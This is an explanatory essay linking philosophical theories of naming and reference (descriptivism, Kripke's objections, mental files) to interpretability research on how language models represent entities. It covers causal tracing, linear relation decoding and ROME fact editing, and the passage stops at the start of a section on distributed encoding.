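# How language models represent the people, places and objects they mention, and whether associated facts can describe those representations

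## Names, descriptions and the vectors inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one small piece at a time. While it processes a sentence about Barack Obama, or about a peach in a box, it computes long lists of numbers, and some of those numbers track who or what the sentence is about. Researchers can often read facts from them, such as a person's profession, the country a city lies in, or the contents of the box. For over a century, philosophers of language have disagreed about whether a name picks out its bearer through the facts that speakers associate with it. The corresponding question for a model is whether its internal record of a person or thing is just a collection of associated facts and, if not, what else it contains.

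An *entity* is a particular person, place or object that a text is about, real or invented. A *mention* is a stretch of text that picks out an entity, such as a name, a pronoun or a description. The *referent* of a mention is the thing it stands for.

### Names as shortened descriptions

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill held that a name stands for its bearer and attributes no properties to it. Dartmouth may be named for its position at the mouth of the river Dart, but if the river changed course, people could still call the town Dartmouth without contradicting themselves. Mill's view seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain how a speaker's use of "Aristotle" comes to refer to Aristotle when nobody alive can point to him.

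Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell independently proposed what philosophers call *descriptivism*, the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it. Sider's *Kripke against Descriptivism* quotes Russell's example of "Homer", which is short for something like "the author of the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*". Kemp's *Russellian semantics* sets out Russell's analysis of such phrases, on which "The F is G" means that exactly one thing is F and that whatever is F is G. "Homer was blind" then means that exactly one person wrote the two epics and that this person was blind. If several people wrote them together, the sentence is false but still meaningful.

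Descriptivism also addresses a puzzle about identity. "Hesperus" was a name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both turned out to be the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" therefore states an astronomical discovery, even though "Hesperus is Hesperus", which is about the same planet, is trivial. Frege explained the difference by separating a name's *reference*, the thing it stands for, from its *sense*, the way it presents that thing. The two names have the same reference but different senses. On the descriptivist reading, the sense of "Hesperus" is a description such as "the body visible in a certain place in the sky in the evening", and the sense of "Phosphorus" is a similar description for the morning.

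Frege himself noticed that speakers may associate different descriptions with the same name. One may think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil and the teacher of Alexander the Great, another as the teacher of Alexander who came from Stagira. A single speaker may also know many things about Aristotle and be unwilling to treat any one of them as the meaning of the name. If "Aristotle" meant "the man who taught Alexander", then "Aristotle taught Alexander" would be true by definition, and a historian could never discover that it was false.

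John Searle's reply, in an article of 1958, was to replace the single description with a cluster. In the version that the philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, the text of three lectures from 1970, put on the blackboard in order to attack it, a speaker believes a family of things about Aristotle, some of which may count for more than others. The referent is the one individual of whom most of them are true, by weight. With properties φ₁ to φₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, each candidate y gets a score:

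score(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + … + wₙφₙ(y)

Here φᵢ(y) is 1 if y has the property and 0 if not. If exactly one candidate scores more than half of the total weight, the name refers to that candidate. Otherwise, it refers to nothing.

Suppose a speaker believes that Aristotle studied under Plato, came from Stagira, taught Alexander and wrote the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Give the belief about the *Ethics* a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1 each, for a total of 5. If one man did all of this except teach Alexander, he scores 4, and the speaker is referring to him but has one false belief about him. Now suppose that one man came from Stagira and studied under Plato, while another wrote the *Ethics* and taught Alexander. The second man scores 3 and the first scores 2, so the speaker's "Aristotle" refers to the second man.

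The philosopher P. F. Strawson proposed a communal version, which pools the facts that a whole group of speakers would write down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names*, Strawson accepted that if half of the list about Socrates were true of one man and half of another, there would be no such person as Socrates. Searle required only that the name's bearer have at least one of the properties in the cluster, not most of them. This condition is so easy to satisfy that it will seldom single anybody out.

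Descriptivism has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, a description gives the *meaning* of a name, so it could replace the name in any sentence. In the weaker version, the speaker uses the description only to *fix the referent*, that is, to settle whom the name is for, and the name may then behave quite differently from the description.

### Kripke's three objections

The modal objection challenges the claim about meaning by considering what might have been the case. Aristotle might never have gone into philosophy or teaching. He would then have lacked every property in the cluster but still have been Aristotle. Searle had conceded this for any single property but insisted that Aristotle necessarily had at least some of those commonly attributed to him; Kripke denied that as well. When people talk about how things might have gone, "Aristotle" still refers to the same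 man, whereas "the teacher of Alexander" can refer to whoever would have had the job. Kripke called an expression that behaves like the name a *rigid designator*. *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity*, a later defence of the cluster view, proposes that Searle used "necessary" to mean true by virtue of meaning, and that part of the criticism therefore doesn't apply to him. Either way, the objection doesn't affect the weaker view that a description only fixes a name's referent.

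Speakers' ignorance is also a problem for the weaker view. An ordinary person who is asked who Richard Feynman is may answer that he is "a physicist or something". The speaker knows that this fits thousands of people, but Kripke judges that they still use "Feynman" as a name for Feynman. Other people have a description that fits only one person but cannot explain it without circularity. They may say that Einstein is the man who discovered the theory of relativity, and that the theory of relativity is Einstein's theory.

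The speaker may also be mistaken. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, a result about the limits of formal proof. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Descriptivism then implies that everyone who says "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" is referring to Schmidt, because only he fits the description, and that their statement is true. Kripke thinks it is obvious that they are referring to Gödel, so their statement is false.

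A descriptivist can try another description, such as "the man to whom people attribute the proof". Kripke answers that people attribute the proof to Gödel by saying things like "Gödel proved it", which credits him only if the name already refers to him. The attribution therefore cannot explain why the name refers to him.

Not everyone shares the intuition about Schmidt. According to Stanley's *What Kripke Should have Said* (2008), Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argue, citing a study of speakers in Hong Kong, that these speakers take "Gödel" in this story to refer to Schmidt. If so, the example is weaker evidence than philosophers have taken it to be, since it may show more about how certain groups use names than about names in general. The Feynman case does not depend on the Schmidt example.

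### Chains of use and mental files

Kripke's alternative, the *causal-historical theory*, explains reference by how a name is passed from speaker to speaker. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to friends, who pass the name on. Someone later in the chain can still refer to that person, even if they have forgotten where they heard the name and know almost nothing about its bearer. Sider, in *Kripke's Theory of Reference*, says that a use of a name refers to an object if and only if a chain of properly linked uses runs back from it to an initial "baptism" of that object with that name. Two uses are properly linked only if the later speaker intends to keep the earlier speaker's referent. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not intend this, so their use of the name for the aardvark is not properly linked to the earlier uses.

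In this account, a description can fix a name's referent at the start of the chain. This happened with Neptune if the astronomer Le Verrier named it, before anyone had seen it, as the planet causing certain disturbances in the orbits of other planets. Later speakers need not know that description. Kripke claimed to offer only a better picture of naming, not a full theory, and a simple chain gives the wrong referent in some cases. The chain for "Santa Claus" leads back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about him. Gareth Evans raised the case of two babies who are accidentally switched shortly after being named. By any ordinary standard, each name now belongs to the child who grew up with it, but the chain leads back to the other child.

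Tracing a chain of speakers explains little about what each of them has in mind, so the theory needs an account of that too. Kamp (2022), in *The links of causal chains*, argues that the links run through individual speakers' mental representations, each labelled with the name. Philosophers who write about *mental files* have a more developed proposal. They compare a thinker's concept of an object to a folder, which the thinker opens on first meeting or hearing of the object and then updates.

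Goodman (2024), in *Mental Files*, traces one early use of the comparison to Strawson, who imagined a mind with a stock of cards, one for each thing it knows about. Someone who learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus throws away two cards and writes one new card with the contents of both. This offers a solution to Frege's puzzle that doesn't need a description for each name, because the discovery changes how the thinker organises the information. François Recanati added that a file refers to the object its information comes from, through perception or testimony for instance, whether or not that object fits what is in the file. On his view, a file about Gödel would still be about him if its entry about incompleteness were false, and in principle even if it lost every entry.

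This view can overlap with descriptivism, though it looks like its opposite. Goodman argues that some files may have a privileged entry that fixes what the file is about, so having files does not by itself rule out reference by description. Philosophers also disagree about how seriously to take the folder picture. Strawson had a second picture, a map on which each known object is a dot and the facts about it are lines running out from the dot, rather than contents stored inside it as in a folder. It is hard to tell which picture is closer to the truth for a human mind, but a language model's internal states can all be inspected.

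### How a transformer builds up its vectors

The usual design for a language model is the *transformer*. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how every token starts out as a generic list of numbers, the same wherever the token occurs, and how the model refines this list from layer to layer in the light of the context. The list that a model holds at one token and one layer is an *activation vector*. It commonly runs to thousands of numbers. A layer works by addition:

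new vector = old vector + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

*Attention* moves information between tokens. The model computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, and converts the matches into weights that sum to 1. The current token then receives an average of those tokens' values, weighted accordingly. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel with different learned parameters, so one head might link verbs to their subjects while another links pronouns to earlier nouns.

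The *MLP*, short for multilayer perceptron, works on one token's vector at a time. Each of its many neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own learned pattern to the vector, scaled by the function's output. An MLP can therefore add information that is not in the text but was stored in the weights during training. This matters for famous names, because a sentence can mention Obama without stating any facts about him.

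In the models discussed here, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once. If attention could reach later tokens, the model would learn to copy the next token instead of predicting it. The designers therefore set the attention weights on all later tokens to zero.

In a left-to-right model, the vector at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it, so information about what a word refers to may appear only at a later word. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which "easy" shows that "it" refers to the class. The vector at "it" can encode a guess, but the settled answer can appear only from "easy" onwards. Similarly, when a name takes up several tokens, the whole name is available only from the last token onwards.

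### Reading a vector and intervening on it

Researchers often suppose that a model encodes a property as a *direction* in the space of activation vectors, so that a vector further along that direction has more of the property. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn that the field uses "feature" both for the direction inside the model and for the thing in the world it stands for. They recommend the philosophers' terms, calling the direction the *vehicle* and the thing it stands for the *content*. Directions may also overlap, which researchers call superposition, so a single number in a vector rarely has a meaning of its own.

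Grammar provides a small example of the main methods. After "The key to the cabinet", a competent model should give "is" a higher probability than "are", and after "The keys to the cabinet", it should favor "are". It makes both predictions at the token "cabinet", which is singular, so the information about whether the subject is singular or plural must come from an earlier token.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activation vectors. A researcher collects the vectors at the last token before the verb from many such sentences, labels each one "singular subject" or "plural subject", and fits weights that separate the two groups. If the probe then accurately classifies vectors from new sentences, the vectors carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

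In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on both sentences and saves the vectors. The researcher then runs the model again on "The key to the cabinet", but replaces the vector at "cabinet" in one layer with the corresponding vector from the plural sentence. The later layers then use the replacement. If the model now assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", something in the copied vector caused the change. The two sentences first differ at "key", and information about that difference must reach "cabinet" by the last layer, so repeating the swap at each token and layer shows roughly where the transfer happens.

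*Steering* adds a direction to the vector and leaves the rest of it in place. The researcher might subtract the average vector for singular subjects from the average for plural ones, then add a multiple of the difference while the model processes the singular sentence. If the model switches to "are", the direction has the expected effect.

A successful probe alone would not have shown this. The vector at "cabinet" depends on everything before it and may carry information that no later layer uses. A probe trained on labelled examples can still find that information. It might also rely on some other property that happens to correlate with the label in the chosen sentences. Millière and Buckner therefore distinguish two conditions for an internal representation. The state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the model must use that information to produce its output. They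 cite work by Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations and found that the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

Interventions also have weaknesses. Patching transfers every difference between two runs, so the sentences have to be well matched. Steering with a large multiple of a vector can produce internal states that ordinary text never would, and the resulting behaviour may reveal little about ordinary processing.

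Millière and Buckner also require that a representation can be wrong about its object, since a state that could never be wrong would hardly represent it. Suppose a model writes "are" after a singular subject. If the probe decodes "plural" from the vector at that moment, and an intervention that shifts the reading to "singular" also corrects the verb, that is good though not conclusive evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. Calling this a misrepresentation requires an independent account of what the state is supposed to be about.

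### Three questions for each experiment

The same methods apply when the property is a fact about an entity. Take a short story in which Vera is a doctor and lives in Oslo, and consider the vector at a later mention of Vera. Each of the experiments on entities bears on at least one of these questions:

- Can facts about the entity be read from the vector?
- Are those facts enough to recover the vector?
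- Do they settle which entity the model treats the text as being about?

A probe that identifies "doctor" and "Oslo" from the vector for Vera shows that these facts can be read from the vector, although the model may not use them. Recovering the vector is the reverse task, and it requires a rule that takes the list of facts and returns the exact vector. If the rule misses part of the vector, that part may encode only the spelling of the name or its position in the sentence, in which case we would learn little from the failure about how the model represents Vera.

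The model's continuation shows what it treats the text as being about. If a researcher changes "doctor" to "lawyer" inside the vector, the model might continue as though Vera had a different profession. The vector would then be closer to a mental file, which stays with its object while an entry changes. The model might instead continue as though the text had turned to some other character who is a lawyer. We would expect that result if the associated facts determined which entity the vector represents, much as a descriptivist takes "Gödel" to refer to Schmidt.

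All of this concerns a model's internal representations. An experiment on activation vectors can show that a model distinguishes Gödel from Schmidt, and even how it does so, without showing what makes the word "Gödel" in its output refer to a logician who once lived in Vienna. That is a separate question, illustrated by the case of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano.

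## The Eiffel Tower: how a model gathers facts about a famous name

A famous landmark is a promising case for describing an entity's representation by facts. A competent model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The prompt doesn't name the city, so the model must get the answer from its weights. In 2022 and 2023, researchers worked out much of how this happens in GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), both small by today's standards. Later papers have tested the account on newer models and revised parts of it.

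Roughly, the account is that the model's early and middle layers add information associated with the Eiffel Tower to the vector at "Tower", the last token of the name. Attention also brings information from "is in the city" to the final token, "of", so that the vector there reflects the kind of answer that would complete the sentence. In later layers, attention uses the vector at "Tower" to add the city to the vector at "of", and the model predicts "Paris".

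### Damaging the name and restoring one vector

The importance of the name's last token came to light through a form of activation patching called *causal tracing*, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced. They run the model on each prompt three times. The first run is an ordinary one, and they save all its vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the name's tokens, so that the model loses most of its information about what the sentence concerns. The third run has the same noise, but at one token and one layer they put back the vector saved from the first run and let the later layers continue from there. The effect of that vector is the difference it makes to the correct answer:

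effect = P(answer, with noise and one vector restored) − P(answer, with noise)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 for a prompt about the location of the Space Needle.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The correct answer had a mean probability of 27.0% in the ordinary run and 8.5% with noise. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss. This effect was the new discovery. Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to turn them into its prediction. When the researchers restored only what the MLPs had added at the last token of the name, over ten neighbouring layers,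 the average gain reached 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Some names don't follow the average pattern. The important token was "Windows" for the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player", and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric". In both cases, the first word is enough to work out the answer, so the model may not need the rest of the name.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two regions of large effects in newer models. All the language models it tested had one region at the entity's tokens and one at the end of the prompt. In the LLaVA-type models it tested, which attach an image encoder to an existing language model, only the late region was active, even though the underlying language model used both. The early lookup therefore seems to depend on how an entity is presented as well as on which entity it is.

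### What the model gathers, and how it picks the answer

Causal tracing shows where useful information is, but not what it consists of or how it moves through the model. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) addressed both questions in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. To study how information moves, they stopped the final token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a window of several layers. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final token before information about the subject does, even in prompts that mention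 them in a different order.

To see what the vector at the end of the name contains, the researchers treated it as though it came from the last layer and checked which tokens it would rank highest as predictions. (Patchscopes, a later method, has a model put such a vector into English.) For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "throws". The researchers then took the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each subject, leaving out common words, and measured what share of them appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. In the initial vectors, averaged over the name's tokens, the share was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. It rose to nearly 50% through the layers, so the model adds most of these associations as it processes the name. The early MLPs add most of them. Switching off ten consecutive layers of these MLPs cut the share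 by about 88%, whereas doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

This is good evidence that the model gathers associations, but an association alone isn't a fact. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Even a correct word doesn't specify the relation. For example, "Google" appears in the list for Chromecast, but the list doesn't show whether Google made the device or only sells it. The vector may encode the relation in a form that this method of reading it misses. Geva and colleagues call the method an approximation, especially in early layers.

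The model still has to select the answer from everything it has gathered. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the answer was the top-scoring word in what at least one layer's attention added to the final token. At that point, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the vector at the name, out of a vocabulary of around 50,000, so attention doesn't simply copy over the most prominent association.

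The attention heads also store part of the knowledge. In 30% of these successful extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, some head had the pairing of subject and answer in its own weights. Such a head could add "Paris" in response to a vector that indicates "Eiffel Tower" but doesn't contain the city. It would then be more accurate to describe that vector as "whatever distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from other things" than as a list of facts. But the heads' weights can't fully explain extraction, because it became up to 50% less frequent when the researchers replaced the name's vectors with versions from earlier layers, before the model had added much to them.

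Models spread each feature over many neurons (superposition), so the MLPs' part in this is less tidy than a lookup table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the lookup with one neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge and one large weight connecting it to an "in San Francisco" feature. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses a similar idealised example, but acknowledges that superposition complicates it.

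Recent work makes the process look even more complicated. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that models based on Alibaba's Qwen family rely more on attention. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traces how individual facts enter the vector at the name and finds backup routes that involve layers that aren't next to each other. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a consensus on the broad sequence, and evidence that several mechanisms contribute to an answer by adding their effects together. The broad sequence has held up well so far, but the idea that each fact is stored in one place in the model has not.

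### A relation as a linear map

If the vector for the Eiffel Tower contains its location, some computation must turn the vector into "Paris". Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, propose that for many relations this computation is close to a very simple one:

object ≈ W·subject + b

Here "subject" is the vector at the last token of the name in some intermediate layer, and "object" is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b, which should work for every subject, so the same pair should take the Eiffel Tower to Paris and the Space Needle to Seattle.

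The researchers derive W and b from the model itself, rather than training them on correct answers as they would train a probe. For a given prompt, the entry of W in row i and column j is the rate at which the ith number in the output changes as the jth number in the subject's vector increases slightly, and b is the output minus W·subject. They do this for eight examples of a relation, average the results, and multiply W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J), because the averages underestimate how strongly the output responds.

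An example with invented numbers shows what this involves. Suppose that a subject's vector has three numbers and the output has two, the first favouring "Paris" and the second "Rome". Leave out the averaging and the constant. The Eiffel Tower has the vector (3, 1, 4), and the model's output is (6.5, 2.5), so it predicts "Paris". Raising the first number in the subject's vector by 0.1 raises the first output by 0.2. Raising the second number by 0.1 raises the second output by 0.2, and changing the third number does nothing. This gives:

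W = [2 0 0; 0 2 0]

b = (6.5, 2.5) − (6, 2) = (0.5, 0.5)

If the Colosseum has the vector (1, 3, 9), the map returns (2.5, 6.5), which means "Rome". If the Louvre has (3, 1, 7), the map returns (6.5, 2.5), the same as for the Eiffel Tower. The two Paris landmarks differ only in the third number, which W doesn't use, so we can't recover the vector from the location. Adding other relations, such as the architect or the year of construction, would narrow down the possible vectors, but there might still be some part of the vector that no relation depends on.

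Hernandez and colleagues tested the method on 47 relations, including facts, common-sense knowledge and word forms, using only cases that the model got right. In 48% of the relations, the map produced the same first token as the full model for most subjects. It did much worse when they applied it to the name's initial vectors, which fits the evidence that early layers add the relevant information. The clearest failure was the relation between a company and its CEO. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried matched the model in more than 6% of cases. Results were generally worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

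In other models too, some relations are encoded more linearly than others. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, found nearly perfect linear encoding for relations between forms of a word, but substantially larger errors for encyclopedic knowledge, especially where one subject has many correct answers.

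*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical construction that is very favourable to the descriptive view. A subject's vector is a stack of short codes, one for the answer to each relation, and the model selects the code for the relation in the prompt. The scheme is efficient because the vector's dimension grows in proportion to the number of relations but only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. In such a model, the facts would be enough to recover a subject's vector, and two subjects with all the same answers would have the same vector. The construction proves that a transformer can work this way, but not that trained models do.

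A true fact can be readable from a model's vectors even when the model is about to write something false. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J nearly 12,000 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then prompted the model to complete it a third time. The model's top prediction was the true answer in only 2% of cases. But when they applied the linear map for the relation to the vectors at the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first in 54% of cases and was among the top three in 71%.

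The researchers also ran the map backwards, to see whether the model uses the information that it reads. Miles Davis played the trumpet and Cat Stevens plays the guitar. To make GPT-J give the guitar as Davis's instrument, they computed how the output would have to change and then which change to Davis's vector should cause this:

change to subject = W⁻¹·(guitar output − trumpet output)

W usually has no well-behaved inverse, so they used an approximate one. In the invented example, the same step changes the tower's vector from (3, 1, 4) to (1, 3, 4), so its first two numbers match the Colosseum's and its third stays the same.

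For relations that are close to linear, this small change worked about as well as replacing Davis's whole vector with Stevens's. That is strong evidence that the model uses these directions, but the test doesn't show which musician the model takes the text to be about. The model would predict "guitar" whether it treats the text as being about a guitar-playing Miles Davis, as it might after the small change, or about Cat Stevens, as it presumably does after the full replacement. Asking where the musician was born could separate the two, but the researchers scored only the predicted instrument.

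### Moving the tower to Rome

Changing a vector affects only one run of the model, so Meng and colleagues make the change last by editing the weights, using a method called ROME (*rank-one model editing*). They treat the second matrix of an MLP, here called M, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the pattern of activity in the MLP's neurons when the model reads a name, and the value is what the MLP then adds to the vector.

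For the Eiffel Tower, they first obtain the key by running the model on short texts that end with the name and averaging the neurons' activity at the last token. They then search for a new value v that makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". The search includes a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a", because an edit can otherwise alter what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. They call this *essence drift*. Finally, they change the matrix so that it returns v for this key:

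M_new = M + (v − Mk)·uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

C, which is estimated from Wikipedia, summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, and using it keeps changes to other stored values small. If we multiply the new matrix by k, the added part gives v − Mk, so the total is v. For any key q with uᵀq = 0, the added part gives zero, so the MLP's output doesn't change.

The edited model places the tower "right across from St. Peter's Basilica in Rome". Meng and colleagues also show on their project page that it answers as if the tower were in Rome when asked how to get to the tower from Berlin. They tested the method on 7,500 invented facts in GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. The edits had little effect on similar subjects, which for the Eiffel Tower might include the Louvre. The original answer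 for these subjects was more probable than the invented one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

Meng and colleagues took this success as confirmation that causal tracing had found where the model stores its facts. On average, edits worked best in roughly the region that tracing had identified. But Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects with editing success fact by fact, using 652 facts in GPT-J, and found no useful relationship. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

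They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Since each layer adds to the same running vector, a strong enough edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. Causal tracing would then still be informative about where the model ordinarily carries a fact, but a successful edit, whether at the traced location or elsewhere, would neither confirm nor contradict the tracing result. We can conclude that ROME made the model write "Rome", but not that it found where the model stores the tower's location and changed it there.

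### Which other facts follow

If someone learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, they should also conclude that it is in Italy and no longer in Paris. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether thousands of edits had such consequences. One example gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The tests counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model knew the necessary facts before the edit. The table shows five of the six tests, with ROME's average scores on GPT-2 XL except where noted.

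| What the test asks | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Does the edit carry over to another name? | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | at least 86.8%, for all models and methods |
| Do logical consequences follow? | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 26.5% |
| Can the model combine the new fact with facts about the new object? | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| Does the edit carry over to a description of the subject? | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
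| Do the subject's unrelated facts stay the same? | Prince's mother | 37.6% |

The sixth test checks whether the model still gives Prince's real siblings after an edit adds a new one. Other combinations of model and method did somewhat better or worse, but all had the same difficulties. Logical consequences were especially hard for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, the score was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because the model knows many more facts that depend on the edited one. The Eiffel Tower would count as a popular subject. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) is one of several more recent attempts to solve the problem.

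Cohen and colleagues examined 200 cases in which the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, edited with ROME, failed one of these tests. The model repeated the old answer in only about a fifth of them. In 45%, it avoided the question, for example by writing "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. The low score for unrelated facts is just as troubling, because an edit to one fact about Prince often changes others that should have nothing to do with it.

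The contrast between names and descriptions is more relevant to reference. Editing a fact about "Prince" nearly always changes the answer for "Prince Roger Nelson" too, but much less often for "the founder of Paisley Park Records". This could mean that both names lead to one internal record of Prince, but because the second name contains the first, they might just share a key. *But is it really in Rome?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports small experiments that favour this less interesting explanation. Editing what "cheese" is made from had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, though it sometimes affected "cheddar" and other kinds. After an edit that made Jeff Bezos's mother tongue French, the model answered French whenever the prompt contained his name, but Spanish for "the founder of Amazon".

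The essay also tested prompts that give the city and leave the model to name the tower. For "The famous tower in Rome is called the", the edited model wrote "Colosseum". With Paris in place of Rome, it wrote "Eiffel Tower", in one case adding that it is in Rome. The edit therefore changed where the model places the Eiffel Tower, but not which landmark it names for each city. Meng and colleagues also note that each direction needs its own edit. During ordinary training, too, models often learn facts in only one direction.

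Timing may explain part of the difficulty with descriptions. To answer a question about the founder of Amazon, the model must first identify that person. If it does so only in later layers, the computation has already passed the MLP that contains the edit. This would resemble the LLaVA-type models in *Too Late to Recall*, which also fail to use the early lookup. The edit's failure to carry over would then show only that the information arrived late, not that the model has separate records for Bezos and the founder of Amazon.

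Cohen and colleagues found that putting the new fact into the prompt worked better than editing the weights. On LLaMA, starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact scored 29 points higher on average than ROME. Such a prompt resembles the sentences in Kripke's modal objection, since people who imagine the Eiffel Tower in Rome are still imagining the Eiffel Tower.

### Is it still the same tower?

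The edited model's text usually sounds as though it is about the same tower, but the text alone seldom shows whether it is. One sample, "The Eiffel Tower is the symbol of Rome", could come from a model that represents the familiar tower in a new location, one that represents a different tower that has always stood in Rome, or one that merely associates the name with Roman words. To tell these apart, we would have to ask the edited model who designed the tower, when it opened and what it is made of, and check whether the answers still match the original.

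Some other edits in Meng and colleagues' samples look more like a change of subject. After they edited GPT-2 XL so that Microsoft had developed the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote that Microsoft had used it for years as a standard for Microsoft Office, which sounds like some other product. The larger GPT-J still described it as a game. They also changed the sport of the ice hockey player Marián Hossa to baseball. The model then produced a complaint about his fastball and described Hossa, who is Slovak, as the first African-American in the big leagues, which fits Jackie Robinson far better. But GPT-2 XL makes things up about people even without editing, so a single odd sentence is weak evidence that it has switched to describing someone else.

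Even an edit that changed only one fact would be a weak test of the cluster theory. Suppose the model associates ten equally weighted facts with the Eiffel Tower, and the edit makes one of them false. The real tower still satisfies the other nine, so by the cluster theory the name still refers to it. A mental-file theorist also expects the name to keep referring to the same tower, because a file can contain errors. That outcome would count only against a crude descriptivism on which "Eiffel Tower" is short for "the famous tower in Paris".

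In Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt, the competing theories pick out different men, but the Eiffel Tower example also lacks a second candidate, since no other tower in Rome has the Eiffel Tower's remaining properties. In a better experiment, facts about the Colosseum would replace most of what the model associates with "Eiffel Tower", and the test would be whether the model then treats the two names as names for one building. ROME is poorly suited to this because, according to *But is it really in Rome?*, a model's performance starts to suffer after about ten edits, although MEMIT, a later method from ROME's developers, can make thousands by spreading them over several layers. The experiment would also have to drop the penalty against essence drift, which is meant to keep edits from changing what the model treats the subject as.

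The order of processing also gives reason to doubt that associated facts fully explain how a model represents the Eiffel Tower. In ROME's account, the key for the Eiffel Tower has to differ from the Louvre's before the MLP can return the right value, so the key can't depend on the facts that the MLP then adds. Facts from earlier layers might help, but the initial vectors contain little beyond the tokens of the name, and few of the associated words can be read from them. Kripke found a similar circularity in identifying someone as "the man to whom people attribute the proof". A model could start from something as simple as the spelling of the name, or from an internal marker for the entity, such as a neuron that responds to one person however a text refers to them.

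## Two mugs with the same properties: the argument from distributed encoding

A list of facts can't single out an object if another object fits the whole list. Suppose someone owns two white mugs from the same shop and thinks of one of them only as "the white mug from that shop". By the cluster theory's scoring rule, both mugs get the full score, so the phrase refers to nothing. A descriptivist would add a fact that separates them, such as that one is on the desk and the other is in the sink. A neural network has a practical version of the same problem. Its record of a mug must be similar enough to its records of other mugs for the network to treat the object as a mug, but different enough to avoid mix-ups.

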